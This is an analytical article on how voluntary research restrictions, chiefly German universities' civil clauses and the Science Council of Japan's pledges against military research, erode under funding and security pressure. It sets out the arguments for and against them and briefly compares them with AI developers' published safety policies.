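# How voluntary limits on research erode under funding and security pressure

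## What a research self-restriction is and how it can erode

A research self-restriction is a rule that an institution or profession sets to bar itself from research that the law allows. Universities, science councils and companies have adopted such rules. The older ones mostly concern work for the military, while some newer ones concern artificial intelligence (AI) systems that their developers may be unable to make safe. Several have since weakened or disappeared, and scholars, university members and governments disagree about why and whether that is a loss.

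In Germany, research self-restriction usually takes the form of a civil clause (Zivilklausel), a university's commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl (2018), in *Introducing civil clauses against expanding military research at German Universities?*, describe it as a voluntary agreement, whereas a law is imposed on others by a legislature and enforced by courts. Opponents of civil clauses point out that German criminal, weapons-control and foreign-trade laws already limit the misuse of militarily useful results. A civil clause covers work that those laws allow.

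A funder's condition is narrower, because it covers only the work that funder pays for. Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, funded only projects with an exclusively civil focus, but a university that took its grants could still do military work with other money. An individual scientist's refusal is narrower still. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, his colleagues went on building the bomb. A self-restriction also binds colleagues who disagree with it, and much of the opposition comes from them. Joachim Krause, a scholar in Kiel who had worked with the German defence ministry on lessons from Afghanistan, objected that a civil clause would hinder that kind of project.

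A restriction that begins as voluntary can later also become law. The University of Bremen adopted the first German civil clause in 1986 as a purely voluntary commitment. Böhm (2026) recounts in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* that disputes over cooperation with the arms industry kept recurring, and that in 2015 the state wrote a civil clause into its higher education act. Since then, Bremen has had both a self-restriction and a law.

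### The main cases

The Science Council of Japan (SCJ) made its first pledge against military research in 1950. Its 210 members represent some 840,000 researchers, according to The Japan Times (February 2017), but the council does not run their laboratories. In Germany, individual universities adopt civil clauses. About ten of these clauses existed at the start of the century, and there were more than sixty by the time Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl wrote.

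AI developers adopted self-restrictions later. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), an early frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Unlike a civil clause, the RSP is conditional, because the company promised to pause only if its safety measures fell behind its models. Physics and biology provide comparison cases, including the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments that molecular biologists called for in 1974.

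| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | The SCJ, a year after its founding, pledges never to do research for war |
| 1967 | The SCJ renews the pledge after news that the US military had helped pay for a conference of the Physical Society of Japan |
| 1986 | The University of Bremen adopts the first German civil clause |
| 2015 | Bremen puts a civil clause into state law; Japan's defence ministry opens a research fund to universities |
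| 2017 | The SCJ affirms its two earlier pledges |
| 2018 | Google publishes its AI principles |
| 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| 2024 | Bavaria forbids civil clauses |
| 2026 | The University of Kassel amends its civil clause |

### Funding pressure and security pressure

Funders can put pressure on a restriction by offering money for the work it forbids. One example is the Japanese fund of 2015, known as the ATLA programme after the defence ministry agency that runs it, the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency. Its budget rose from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥600 million in the second and ¥11 billion for fiscal 2017, more than 36 times the first year's amount (The Japan Times, March 2017).

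The same pressure can build up without a military offer. Universities run on a basic budget plus third-party funding (Drittmittel in German), which is outside research money such as grants and contracts. If the basic budget shrinks, laboratories depend more on outside money, and a rule that closes off one source of it becomes harder to keep. Supporters of civil clauses have therefore also asked for better basic funding. The SCJ's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) similarly called for more money for civilian research that scientists direct themselves and can publish freely.

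It is hard to say how strong this pressure is in Germany. The broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found in 2013 that state universities were taking growing sums from the Pentagon and the German defence ministry. But Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl note that cost data are not readily available, and that political parties' calls for more openness had gone unanswered.

Security pressure is a state's demand for the restricted research, backed by an external threat, law or public opinion. In Germany, the threat was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In Japan, the demand came earlier, in the 2013 National Security Strategy, which called for government, business and universities to work together on defence technology.

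The ATLA programme grew out of that strategy, so it combined both pressures. A university that accepts such a grant may need the money, agree with the aim, or both, and it is hard to tell which from the acceptance alone. Cases where the two pressures can be told apart are more informative, such as a well-funded institution that drops its rule after a security shock, or a poor one that keeps it. Opinion inside a university does not always follow the state either. In a ballot at Kassel in 2026, 82 per cent of the students who voted wanted to keep the civil clause, according to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from staff who also campaigned to keep it.

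### Dual-use research

Most disputes over what these rules cover concern dual-use research, whose results can serve both civilian and military ends. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl give the example of an American football helmet that researchers built with pouches of non-Newtonian fluid to protect players' brains from off-centre blows. The idea arose during work on military helmets and body armour, and the result is useful in both football and the military.

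No one can tell from the helmet itself whether the research behind it was civilian, so Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl relay four questions about the circumstances: who pays, who sets the topic, who controls the results and who decides on publication. By these criteria, the ATLA programme is much closer to military than civilian research. The SCJ complained in 2017 that the agency chose proposals for their likely use in future defence equipment and that its own officials, not outside experts, oversaw the projects. The council also worried that secrecy could restrict publication, but did not claim that it had. The four questions are less useful when an army adopts a result ten years after a purely civilian grant produced it. Supporters and opponents of civil clauses disagree about whether this gap makes a limit unworkable.

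### Five routes of erosion

A self-restriction can erode in at least five ways, and only two of them, rewriting and override, involve an open decision against it.

A restriction can erode through reinterpretation, when its wording stays the same but is read to forbid less. In 2016 a planned degree course for women in computing, run jointly by Hochschule Bremen (a university of applied sciences) and the personnel office of the German armed forces, set off a dispute over the civil clause in state law. The state government answered that the clause excluded military purposes that conflict with the constitution, and that the armed forces, as a defensive army, act within the constitution. On that reading, hardly any cooperation with them could break the clause. A lawyer's opinion instead read "peaceful" in the clause as "non-military", which ruled out any cooperation.

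A restriction falls into disuse when it remains in place but nobody applies it. The Kassel clause of 2013 may be an example. It had no review committee, and Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl report the criticism that this left it with only symbolic value. Researchers may still have followed the clause, but nobody had the job of checking.

Relocation moves the work to a body that the rule does not cover. In Germany, opponents of civil clauses warn that military grants would simply go to private institutes. Ernst Schmachtenberg, then rector of RWTH Aachen, saw relocation as a remedy. He thought armaments research was unsuitable for an open-minded university and said that if politicians wanted it, institutes created only for that purpose should do it.

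An institution may also rewrite its own rule by amending or deleting it. Kassel's senate voted on 4 November 2026 to change the clause, dpa-AFX reported in *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). The change is in the preamble to the university's basic constitution, according to Universität Kassel's podcast page *Zivilklausel*. Staff who opposed a draft from before the vote said it removed the explicit reference to civil purposes.

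Override occurs when a higher authority voids or forbids an institution's rule, taking the choice away from the institution. Bavaria did this with an act of July 2024, which makes it "unzulässig" (impermissible) to restrict research to civilian uses (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). The ban survived a court challenge in March 2026, when the court found the part of the complaint against the ban inadmissible. No university or faculty was among the applicants (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026).

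### What the study of institutions adds

Political scientists have a similar list for institutions in general. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on advanced political economies, Streeck and Thelen complained that their colleagues tended to understate change or to treat all of it as minor adjustment. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Hacker argued that American social protection shrank while the rules of most programmes stayed the same. Some of this shrinkage was inadvertent, and some happened because opponents who could not repeal popular programmes blocked every attempt to update them.

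In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen adopt four types of change from Streeck and Thelen. Displacement replaces existing rules with new ones. Layering puts new rules on top of or beside old ones. The rules stay the same in both drift and conversion, but in drift their impact changes because conditions around them have shifted, while in conversion people deliberately put them to new use.

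The match with the five routes is partial. Reinterpretation has nearly the same definition as conversion. Disuse overlaps with drift, since in both cases people neglect a rule while circumstances change. But drift requires that the rule once had an effect, and some self-restrictions may never have had one. Those would be cases of symbolic adoption, in which people adopt a rule for the approval it brings without changing what they do. Relocation resembles layering in Hacker's sense, in which reformers who cannot dismantle an institution build another one next to it.

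Rewriting is closest to what Hacker calls revision, the formal reform, replacement or elimination of a policy. Mahoney and Thelen would count a full replacement as displacement and a modest amendment as layering. Neither scheme has a separate category for override. It is a kind of displacement, but these types classify changes by what happens to the rule, not by who changes it. Who changes it makes a large difference for a self-restriction, because a university that deletes its own clause can adopt another one next year, while a Bavarian university cannot.

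Both works also propose a way to predict which type will occur, based on whether defenders of the old rule can block formal change and whether the rule leaves people discretion in applying it. Hacker's second condition also includes the strength of a policy's supporters. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their grid of these conditions from Hacker's, but the two grids give different predictions in all four cells.

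| Can defenders block formal change? | Discretion in applying the rule | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little | Drift | Layering |
| Yes | Much | Conversion | Drift |
| No | Little | Layering | Displacement |
| No | Much | Revision | Conversion |

This is partly because Mahoney and Thelen assume that people strong enough to stop a repeal can usually stop a reinterpretation too. In Hacker's account, how a policy is run day to day depends mainly on the policy's own features, whatever happens in the legislature. Suppose a university has a loosely worded civil clause that students and staff would defend in the senate. Hacker's grid predicts that administrators will reinterpret it, while Mahoney and Thelen's predicts that it will stay as it is and slowly stop mattering. Which prediction is more accurate probably depends on whether anyone besides the administrators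 sees individual projects and can object to them.

Hacker also claims that when quiet erosion wears down support for a policy, open repeal becomes easier later. Kassel fits this only in part. Its clause had no committee behind it from 2013, yet the student ballot showed that students still clearly supported it, and the senate amended it in 2026 anyway.

### Where the views divide

People disagree about whether the restrictions ever prevented any research. If a university had no prospect of weapons research in the first place, its clause prevented nothing and repeal will change little. Good evidence of an effect would be projects that a university refused, or that researchers never proposed because of the rule, but there is no record of proposals that were never written. People will see the recent repeals as a formality or as the loss of a real limit, depending on whether they think most of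 the clauses were symbolic or effective.

People disagree about whether funding pressure or security pressure ended the rules that did constrain research. The answer affects the remedy, because better basic budgets would help a university turn down a defence contract but would not help it against a legislature that has decided civil clauses endanger national security.

How much a restriction's design matters is also disputed. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl argue that a clause in a university's constitution binds more firmly than a senate resolution, and they favour review committees and public registers of outside funding. Bremen's higher education act provides for such a register, which lists donors and sums. Restrictions with these safeguards may last longer, but the institutions that adopted the safeguards may have been the ones already committed to their restrictions, in which case copying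 the safeguards would achieve less. Better drafting also could not have saved a Bavarian university's clause.

It is unclear whether AI companies resemble universities closely enough for the older record to apply to them. Both write their own rules and can rewrite them, and both do work that the state wants. But a company answers to investors and races against competitors, and it has no senate where students and staff can vote on changes to the rules.

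## The case for lifting the restrictions

Most opponents of civil clauses want researchers to decide for themselves whether to work with the armed forces. In 2024 Johann-Dietrich Wörner, then president of the engineering academy Acatech, said that nobody should force universities to do military research or forbid them from doing it, but that no German university should ever develop a strategic offensive weapon.

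Wörner's remarks appear in a press review attached to Rieck's *Zeitenwende?* (2024), an analysis for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a think tank close to the Christian Democrats (CDU). Rieck, a historian at Potsdam, opposes civil clauses but expects the benefits of lifting them to come slowly, mostly through the training of experts. He denies that German science has become militarised since reunification. The defence ministry's research spending fell behind that of other ministries in the 1990s, and by 2020 the federal research ministry was spending eight times as much. He also warns universities not to expect military money to fix their finances, because the sums would be small and underfunding by the states is the bigger problem.

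### Academic freedom as an individual right

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees the freedom of science, research and teaching. The legal case against civil clauses depends on who holds that freedom. According to Horn (2012), a professor of public law at Marburg, it belongs to individual researchers and protects them from the state, including state universities. A university also has academic freedom, but only to make free research possible, so a senate majority cannot use it to take away a colleague's freedom.

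Horn accepts limits on academic freedom only if they have a basis in a formal statute and protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life or health. Someone must then weigh the two interests in the specific case. Supporters of civil clauses say these clauses protect peace. Horn agrees that peace has constitutional rank, but he reads the Basic Law as outlawing only deliberate disturbances of the peace between nations, above all a war of aggression. Since Article 87a provides for armed forces to defend the country, defence research does not conflict with the constitution, and a blanket ban on it does not meet Horn's conditions.

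Horn objects even to mild clauses that only require researchers to report military projects, because such clauses also influence the choice of topics. He fears that a university that commits its research to peace will go on to commit it to animal welfare, climate protection or religion, until it has an official position on everything.

Other legal scholars agree with much of this. Herzmann (2011), in *Friedlichkeitsforderungen an die universitäre Forschung als rechtliche Sackgasse*, argued that neither university autonomy nor the constitutional goal of peace can justify a civil clause, whoever enacts it. A lawful clause would require an amendment to the Basic Law, and probably also a procedure for universities to decide case by case. Sachs (2013), in *Grenzen der Forschungsfreiheit und Aufnahme einer Zivilklausel in die Grundordnung*, drew on advice he had given to the University of Cologne's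 senate, which rejected a proposed clause. He found no constitutional principle against all military activity and thought that a restriction would need at least an act of parliament. Bremen has such an act, but the objection that no constitutional principle supports the ban still applies.

The German Association of University Professors took the same side. Rieck's press review summarises a later article by Joachim Krause, the Kiel scholar, which said the association's 2014 resolution called civil clauses unconstitutional. Krause wanted education ministers to adopt the resolution and penalise universities that applied their clauses. When North Rhine-Westphalia planned to commit universities to a sustainable and peaceful world, the association's branch there set out its reasons. Löwer and Gärditz wrote in *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Hochschulverbandes* that science serves only the truth and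 that a ban on military research would undoubtedly be unlawful. They could tolerate the state's wording as an aspiration but objected to letting universities turn it into detailed rules.

Krause had argued in a 2014 article for the magazine Forschung & Lehre that most campaigners for civil clauses wanted political control over research and teaching, and that social scientists suffered most from it. At the Free University of Berlin, campaigners demanded the closure of a research centre on governance in areas where the state is weak, calling its work war research. In Frankfurt they attacked a project on security culture after the university adopted its clause in 2013. In Tübingen, he wrote, people cited the clause to bully researchers. None of his examples involves developing weapons, so they support his worry that people can use a clause against subjects they dislike. But he does not report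 that any university stopped one of these projects.

Legal scholars have also defended civil clauses. Erhard Denninger, a law professor in Frankfurt, concluded in a 2009 opinion for the German trade unions' Hans Böckler Foundation that a civil clause is lawful, according to a Bundestag paper from that year. Stuby answered Horn directly in *Streit um die Zivilklausel* in 2013. He saw no reason why a university should not commit itself to peaceful purposes through a proper democratic procedure. He argued that professors are entitled to basic equipment but not to the additional money that university bodies distribute. He added that more than 400 other German institutions could still do military research, so the variety of research was safe.

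Stuby's point about money is convincing when the university pays for the research. It is weaker when a professor brings in an outside defence grant, because the university then has to forbid the project rather than decline to fund it. The 400 other institutions are also little help to a professor who would have to change jobs to do the work.

Universities routinely shape their own profiles, for example by deciding which chairs to create. TU Darmstadt justified its civil clause in this way, as a value the university stands for alongside academic freedom and researchers' own responsibility. According to Universität Freiburg's *Senat beschließt Zivilklausel* (2014), its clause commits research to peaceful goals while preserving academic freedom, and the university's leadership reports each year on whether it met those goals. Löwer and Gärditz might tolerate such a clause as an aspiration, although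 Horn would not. But if academic freedom takes priority whenever it conflicts with the clause, the university can declare a peaceful profile but not enforce it against a professor who disagrees.

The argument from individual freedom also limits governments, because if the choice belongs to researchers, a state cannot order them to work with the military. *Zum Abschuss freigegeben* (Stemmler, 2026) reports that Bavaria's constitutional court drew a similar line in 2026, when it let the state ban civil clauses but not compel cooperation.

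Defenders also accuse their opponents of being selective about autonomy. In *Sicherung der Hochschulautonomie* (2014), the parliamentary leaders of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, praised university autonomy for letting universities set their own research priorities. In 2023 the CDU's leader, Friedrich Merz, called for an end to civil clauses. When the liberal FDP proposed abolishing them in Hesse, the student parliament at Marburg objected in *Zivilklausel umsetzen statt Krieg und Gewalt an die Hochschulen zu tragen!* (2025) that the bill undermined universities' right to govern themselves. Horn's position is at least consistent, because for him autonomy exists to serve researchers' freedom. Rieck trusts universities more and wants state governments to stay out as far as possible. He would let a faculty, an institute or a senate committee review individual projects, but not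 a student parliament, which he thinks lacks the expertise.

### The armed forces of a democracy

Civil clauses often cover much more than weapons. Rieck writes that they regularly rule out defence ministry funding and cooperation with military bodies and staff, and that this can extend to events and internships. He thinks a ban this broad reflects deep distrust of both the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) and the publicly funded research system.

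*Der Preis der Freiheit* (Neitzel and Rieck, 2024) calls the Bundeswehr a constitutional body. German lawyers usually reserve that term for institutions such as parliament and the federal government, but the argument does not depend on that label. The Basic Law provides for armed forces, parliament controls their use, and the state has a duty to protect the country. A public university that refuses all contact with the armed forces is therefore rejecting a lawful part of the democratic state that funds it. Rieck would reverse the burden of proof by requiring critics of a project to show that it endangers the university's civilian character.

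The University of Kassel angered opponents of the restrictions when it ended an agreement with the arms manufacturers Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and Rheinmetall on a programme combining study with work experience. Roland Koch, a former premier of Hesse, called the decision unwise, unfair and, given what young Ukrainians were going through, morally wrong. He pointed out that the university was going beyond limits on research by refusing to help train the companies' employees.

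Critics in Japan make a similar complaint about the SCJ. In *"Academics' Diet" Employs Anti-Japanese Double Standard* (2020), the conservative commentator Yoshiko Sakurai quotes Itsunori Onodera, a former defence minister, as saying that Japanese graduate schools turned away graduates of the country's National Defense Academy while admitting Chinese students who had served in China's army. He also said that the SCJ opposed research funded by Japan's defence ministry but did not object when Osaka, Kyoto and other universities took money from the US military.

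If Onodera is right, the double standard is hard to defend. But American money prompted the SCJ's 1967 pledge. The council could also have been consistent by opposing both kinds of funding. A pledge against research for war does not require anyone to reject a student, so lifting it would not necessarily change who gets into graduate school.

Defenders of the restrictions reply that a constitution can permit an army without obliging every public institution to work for it. The Basic Law itself recognises a right to refuse military service on grounds of conscience. The Humanistische Union, a civil rights organisation, argues in *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* that a civil clause carries out the constitution's commitment to peace. Stuby accepts national defence but says the constitution's provision for it does not cover NATO's worldwide fight against terrorism or humanitarian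 interventions.

Denninger's 2015 essay *Das Staatsziel Frieden* does not discuss civil clauses, but it gives some support to both sides. He finds a commitment to peace throughout the Basic Law but insists that it must not leave Germany defenceless. He also points out that Germany exports weapons and military goods worth several billion euros every year. A university might therefore trust the Bundeswehr and still refuse to work with an arms company, because it cannot know which army will use the results. That is a good reason for a narrower clause, but not for refusing to have soldiers at a seminar.

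### A changed threat

Neitzel and Rieck concede that people can debate whether pacifism is morally superior in peacetime. But they call it a luxury that Germany can no longer allow itself with a war two hours' flight from Berlin. They reason that deterrence needs capable forces, capable forces need a strong arms industry, and that industry needs excellent military research. In their view, universities that stay out of that research weaken the whole chain.

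This view gained support after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then the federal research minister, asked whether civil clauses still suited the times. In 2024 the expert commission that advises the German government on research and innovation recommended rethinking the separation between civilian and military research, and ending it where necessary. Klaus Kappen, Rheinmetall's chief technology officer, called the civil clause "a relic of the past" in The Japan Times in 2025. His company would benefit from access to university laboratories, which is a reason to give his opinion less weight than the commission's.

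The claim that the rules come from safer times is only partly true. The SCJ made its first two pledges during the Cold War, and Bremen adopted its clause in 1986, when Soviet troops were still stationed in East Germany. But most German clauses are more recent, and the universities that adopted them between 2000 and 2018 may well have assumed that a major war in Europe was unlikely.

Rieck himself reports that many defenders see the clauses as a barrier against a repeat of the world wars, when German scientists willingly joined the war effort. Their case was never based on safety, and a new war does not remove their worry and may increase it. Gerald Wagner made a different objection in the newspaper FAZ in 2022, writing that Germany's security situation may have changed, but the conditions for research at its universities had not.

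Sakurai makes a related argument about Japan, saying that the 1950 pledge reflected the wishes of the American occupation authorities, who wanted to keep the country weak. Her evidence is a 1953 letter in which the SCJ's first president described the authorities' extraordinary interest in founding the council. The letter doesn't show that the Americans wrote the pledge. The SCJ also renewed it 15 years after the occupation ended in 1952.

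The German government's spending also weakens the argument from urgency. Neitzel and Rieck report that the defence ministry cut its project funding for research and technology from €530 million in 2022 to €324 million in 2023 and €200 million for 2024, which they find strange. While the government was making these cuts, civil clauses were probably not the main obstacle to more military research.

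### Work that moves elsewhere

Opponents also argue that research a university refuses will be done elsewhere. Rieck says that civil clauses hardly affect Germany's non-university institutes, which do most of its top research. The Fraunhofer Society's applied research institutes can take military contracts that a university turns down, and the university then loses the money and the chance to train specialists. Aerospace research survived at universities after the Second World War, but from 1955 it gradually moved, for other reasons, to what is now the German Aerospace Center, where the large projects are. AI developers similarly argue that if they stopped alone, their rivals would continue.

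Neitzel and Rieck say that some German universities have cited their civil clauses when turning down projects, including work on using AI to improve munitions manufacturing. This is some of the most direct evidence that such clauses have had an effect. But they do not name the universities or say whether another institute took on the work, so the example is not evidence that the research moved elsewhere.

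Krause's figures from 2014 suggest that universities received little defence funding. In 2010 the defence ministry spent almost €1.1 billion on outside research and development, of which universities received €4.3 million, or about 0.4 per cent. This was less than 0.1 per cent of their third-party funding. Even at Kiel, which worked with the Bundeswehr more than most, the ministry provided only 1.1 per cent of third-party income between 2008 and 2012. Krause used these numbers to argue that fears of militarisation were baseless, and they are persuasive on that point.

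It is hard to blame civil clauses for the lack of military research. Krause counted only five institutions with real clauses at the time, because he left out those that had adopted vague peace goals to quiet their critics. Hundreds of others were free to take defence money, yet together they received very little. These figures better fit Wagner's argument that weapons research is specialised work for government ministries and rarely belongs in public universities.

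Defenders who only want to keep armaments research out of their own university can accept that some work moves elsewhere, as Ernst Schmachtenberg did at Aachen. People who want less weapons research in the world have more reason to be troubled when it moves.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that restrictions endanger national security. Onodera says that researchers at Hokkaido University were doing well in the ATLA programme until the SCJ intervened, and that professors elsewhere then withdrew their applications one after another. If he is right, the SCJ's pledge did prevent research, at least at those universities. But if the same work simply continued in company laboratories, Japan's defence lost much less than he suggests. Opponents of the restrictions could hold both views by arguing that the work moves but is done less well, because the best people for it are at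 universities. To show that, they would need to follow particular projects after a university refused them, which neither Onodera nor Neitzel and Rieck do.

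## The case for keeping the restrictions

### Binding science in advance

Supporters of the restrictions usually begin with what scientists did before 1945. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments for keeping public research civilian. Two of its contributors, the historians Mark Walker and Monika Renneberg, describe the German record. In the First World War, most scientists served as ordinary soldiers, but a minority worked on aircraft, early radar and chemical weapons, and nearly all of them backed the war uncritically. In the Second World War, even scientists who opposed the Nazis ended up in the armed forces or in military research. The pressure to find war work grew after the defeat at Stalingrad, as the army drafted more men.

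Walker and Renneberg also point out that in the 1930s Hitler insisted in public that he wanted peace and was rearming only to protect Germany. Scientists who joined in could believe they were helping to defend their country. The main reason for making a rule in advance is that people who decide in the middle of a crisis are likely to find the government's request reasonable, whatever the government intends. On this view, a civil clause would be useless if the university dropped it as soon as a threat appeared.

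The Allies drew a similar lesson when they banned military research at the technical university in Berlin as it reopened in 1946. The university had worked on the V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. At the opening, the British general E. P. Nares said that a scientist must ask "Will it be put to good use?" as well as "Can I do a good job?" Altmann and colleagues call this ban Germany's first civil clause, but it became a self-restriction only when the university's senate reaffirmed it in 1991, five years after Bremen adopted its own clause. Japanese scientists restricted themselves much earlier. The Science Council of Japan attributed its pledges of 1950 and 1967 to remorse for scientists' part in the war and fear that the same could happen again.

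The same history can also support the case against restrictions. Allied scientists did war research too, and a rule like Bremen's would have kept them out of the fight against Hitler. A government like Hitler's could also have easily overridden a university. The argument for restrictions is more convincing in less extreme cases, where a university can still refuse, such as when an elected government exaggerates a threat or sells weapons to a country that misuses them.

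### The constitution's commitment to peace

German supporters also have a legal argument. In the preamble to the Basic Law, the German people declare their will to serve world peace in a united Europe. Article 26 makes it unconstitutional to deliberately disturb peaceful relations between nations, especially by preparing a war of aggression, and requires parliament to make this a crime. Supporters conclude that peace is an aim of the constitution as a whole, a principle German lawyers call Friedensfinalität.

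Denninger gave a detailed version of this reading in 2015. He also cited Article 1, which describes human rights as the basis of peace in the world, and Article 9, which bans associations that work against understanding between nations. He argued that because all these passages point the same way, one may presume, unless someone shows otherwise, that peace is a Staatsziel, a goal the state has a legal duty to pursue. Courts have occasionally enforced such language. In 1950 Hesse's constitutional court relied on a similar passage in the state's own constitution when it banned a far-right party's rally at a monument to the victory over France in 1871.

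Other lawyers read the Basic Law more narrowly. Karl Doehring called it hasty, imprecise and dangerous to derive a general duty from the constitution's spirit. He thought the only legally binding part was the duty to obey international law, especially its ban on aggression. Denninger replied that a prohibition can also express a goal. But he agreed with critics that "positive peace", meaning more than the absence of war and violence, is too vague for courts to apply.

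The disagreement affects whether the commitment to peace can limit academic freedom. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl report that Denninger and Bernd Hoppe, a lawyer in Kassel, think it is strong enough to do so, while Friedhelm Hufen, a law professor in Mainz, reads Article 26 as narrowly as Horn does. Even if Denninger is right, a constitution that provides for armed forces can hardly require universities to avoid the military, though it may give them a legitimate reason to do so.

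Hubig (2012), a philosopher at TU Darmstadt, tried to avoid this conflict by separating goals, which are desirable states of affairs such as health or peace, from purposes, which are the particular results someone wants to bring about. He argued that a commitment to peaceful goals takes away nobody's freedom, because violence restricts freedom and so freedom depends on peace. But military purposes such as protection, reconnaissance or immediate defence can serve a peaceful goal. He therefore supported a proposed clause for Darmstadt that made peaceful goals compulsory but said only that research "should" serve civilian purposes. A researcher could pursue a military purpose as an exception, but would have to justify it openly within the university.

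Kassel's 2013 clause had almost exactly this wording. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl report criticism that it left considerable room for military use, but Hubig saw the room for exceptions as an advantage. He also put the burden of proof on the researcher who wants an exception, whereas Rieck would put it on the project's critics. Hubig compared a university's rules to a railway timetable, which does not threaten travellers' freedom as long as they can travel another way, but a professor's alternative to following the rules may be to find a new job.

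### Money, official direction and secrecy

When the Science Council of Japan affirmed its older pledges in 2017, in response to the ATLA programme, it argued mostly from how science works. It reasoned that scientists owe society the sound development of science, and that because political powers have often restricted research or mobilised it for their own ends, researchers need autonomy and above all the freedom to publish. The council argued that the government is more likely to steer what it calls research for military security, meaning research that serves national security by military means, and to demand secrecy during and after a project. It therefore objected to ATLA's choice of topics and to the supervision of research by officials.

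Three weeks later, a committee gave fuller reasons in the Science Council of Japan's report on research for military security, *軍事的安全保障研究について* (2017). The committee classed the ATLA programme as a form of commissioned research. It worried that secrecy would hinder joint work with foreign researchers and students, and that students and young scientists would have fewer career options.

For these reasons, the council wanted more money for civilian research. It also wanted every university to review proposals that might count as research for military security, assessing their aims, methods and possible applications on technical and ethical grounds. It asked learned societies to write guidelines for their own fields. It did not ask universities to reject such proposals automatically.

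As early as 1973, Hubig recalls, TU Darmstadt's assembly refused commissioned military research and any project under military secrecy, because such research did not fit a university's task of research and teaching. This kind of objection depends on the terms of the funding. If a defence ministry let outside experts run its programme and guaranteed free publication, much of the council's argument would no longer apply, although the argument from history still would. Civilian companies often want secrecy and control too, so a university that takes the objection seriously would have to turn down some of their contracts.

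Supporters also have an answer to Wörner's view that researchers should decide for themselves. FONAS, an association of scientists who work on disarmament, warned in February 2025 that without civil clauses the whole ethical decision would fall on individual scientists, just as grants and career incentives were drawing them towards military topics. A university with enough basic funding can turn down the only large grant in a field more easily than a young researcher on a short contract can. Ernst Schmachtenberg's refusal of armaments research at Aachen came from the same concern. According to Hubig, when Schmachtenberg was asked about rich universities such as MIT and Imperial College London, where armaments research is a major source of money, he called for better basic funding instead.

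Supporters believe governments are deliberately adding to this pressure. In March 2024 the German research ministry called for funding incentives for civilian and military researchers to collaborate, and in their 2025 agreement the coalition parties promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research. On a page at the University of Kassel, the education union GEW placed the senate's 2026 vote to weaken the civil clause in the context of such political and economic pressure. Less partisan bodies are also uneasy. A joint committee of the DFG, Germany's main research funder, and the national academy Leopoldina accepted that calls to revise the peaceful commitments might make political sense, but warned that research must protect itself from becoming a plaything of power politics.

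### Cooperation across borders

Supporters argue that foreign partners trust a laboratory more if it does no military work. In June 2024, the directors of DESY, a large accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether it should still do only civilian and peaceful research, and opponents of a change soon started a petition. Alexander Glazov, a physicist there, writes in Altmann and colleagues' collection that large research machines depend on money from many countries. Russia paid about 27 per cent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. Glazov thinks that military research would make future contributions from abroad highly unlikely. He also fears that it could make DESY, which is in the middle of a large city, a target for cyberattacks or, in a war, physical attacks.

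John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, believes that staying away from military work helped CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to host teams from countries hostile to each other, including India and Pakistan, and Iran and the United States. CERN's founding convention rules out military work. Ellis once went with a CERN director-general to discuss a collaboration, and the meeting ended early after the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN does collaborate with some institutes that also do military research, but only where a fence separates the military groups from the civilian ones.

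But civilian status did not preserve cooperation with Russia after 2022. DESY banned joint publications with scientists at Russian and Belarusian institutions, and CERN let its agreements with institutes in both countries expire in 2024. Military work does not always prevent cooperation either. CERN has hosted Israeli teams, even though public universities in Israel do military research. Keeping military work in separate buildings or on separate campuses may therefore be enough for some partners, although Ellis doubts DESY would want a fence across its site.

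A civil clause could also help a university treat its partners consistently. Jonathan Beullens, another contributor to the collection, argues that it provides a single criterion for work with China, Turkey, Israel, the United States and everyone else. Applying it this way would avoid the double standard that Onodera complained of in Japan. Scientists for Future's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026) proposes more broadly that universities respond to international tension with more peace research and technology assessment, and that they develop an alternative to thinking only in terms of confrontation.

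### The dual-use objection

All four arguments depend on being able to tell military research from civilian research. Opponents say this is no longer possible because so many results have both uses. This was one of the reasons for changing the clause in Kassel.

As Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) explain, "dual use" can also refer to technology that people could use to do harm, but a civil clause deals only with the overlap between civilian and military uses. In a debate with Wörner (Wörner and Alt 2022), Peter-André Alt, then president of the German Rectors' Conference, called it a truism that research results can serve several purposes. Stefan Stache, a union representative in Kassel's senate, agreed that armies using civilian goods was nothing new. He said in Zivile Uni Kassel's press release that the purpose of the research is what counts, and that people can tell civilian purposes from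 military ones.

The Science Council of Japan's committee reached a similar conclusion, although it admitted that the distinction is not easy to draw. It argued that scientists cannot fully control how others use their results (the "exit"), so they should judge carefully before the work begins (the "entrance"). The committee rejected two simpler rules. One was to treat all basic research as civilian, but some basic research is meant to lead to military applications. The other was to allow defensive technology and refuse offensive technology, but the two are often hard to separate.

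The distinction often becomes clearer as a technology develops. Hubig notes that engineers who optimise a system usually specialise it, so a version for one use becomes less suitable for another. Jürgen Scheffran, a peace researcher in Hamburg, suggests looking for the points where civilian and military versions of a technology diverge and describing them with measurable parameters, as export controls already do.

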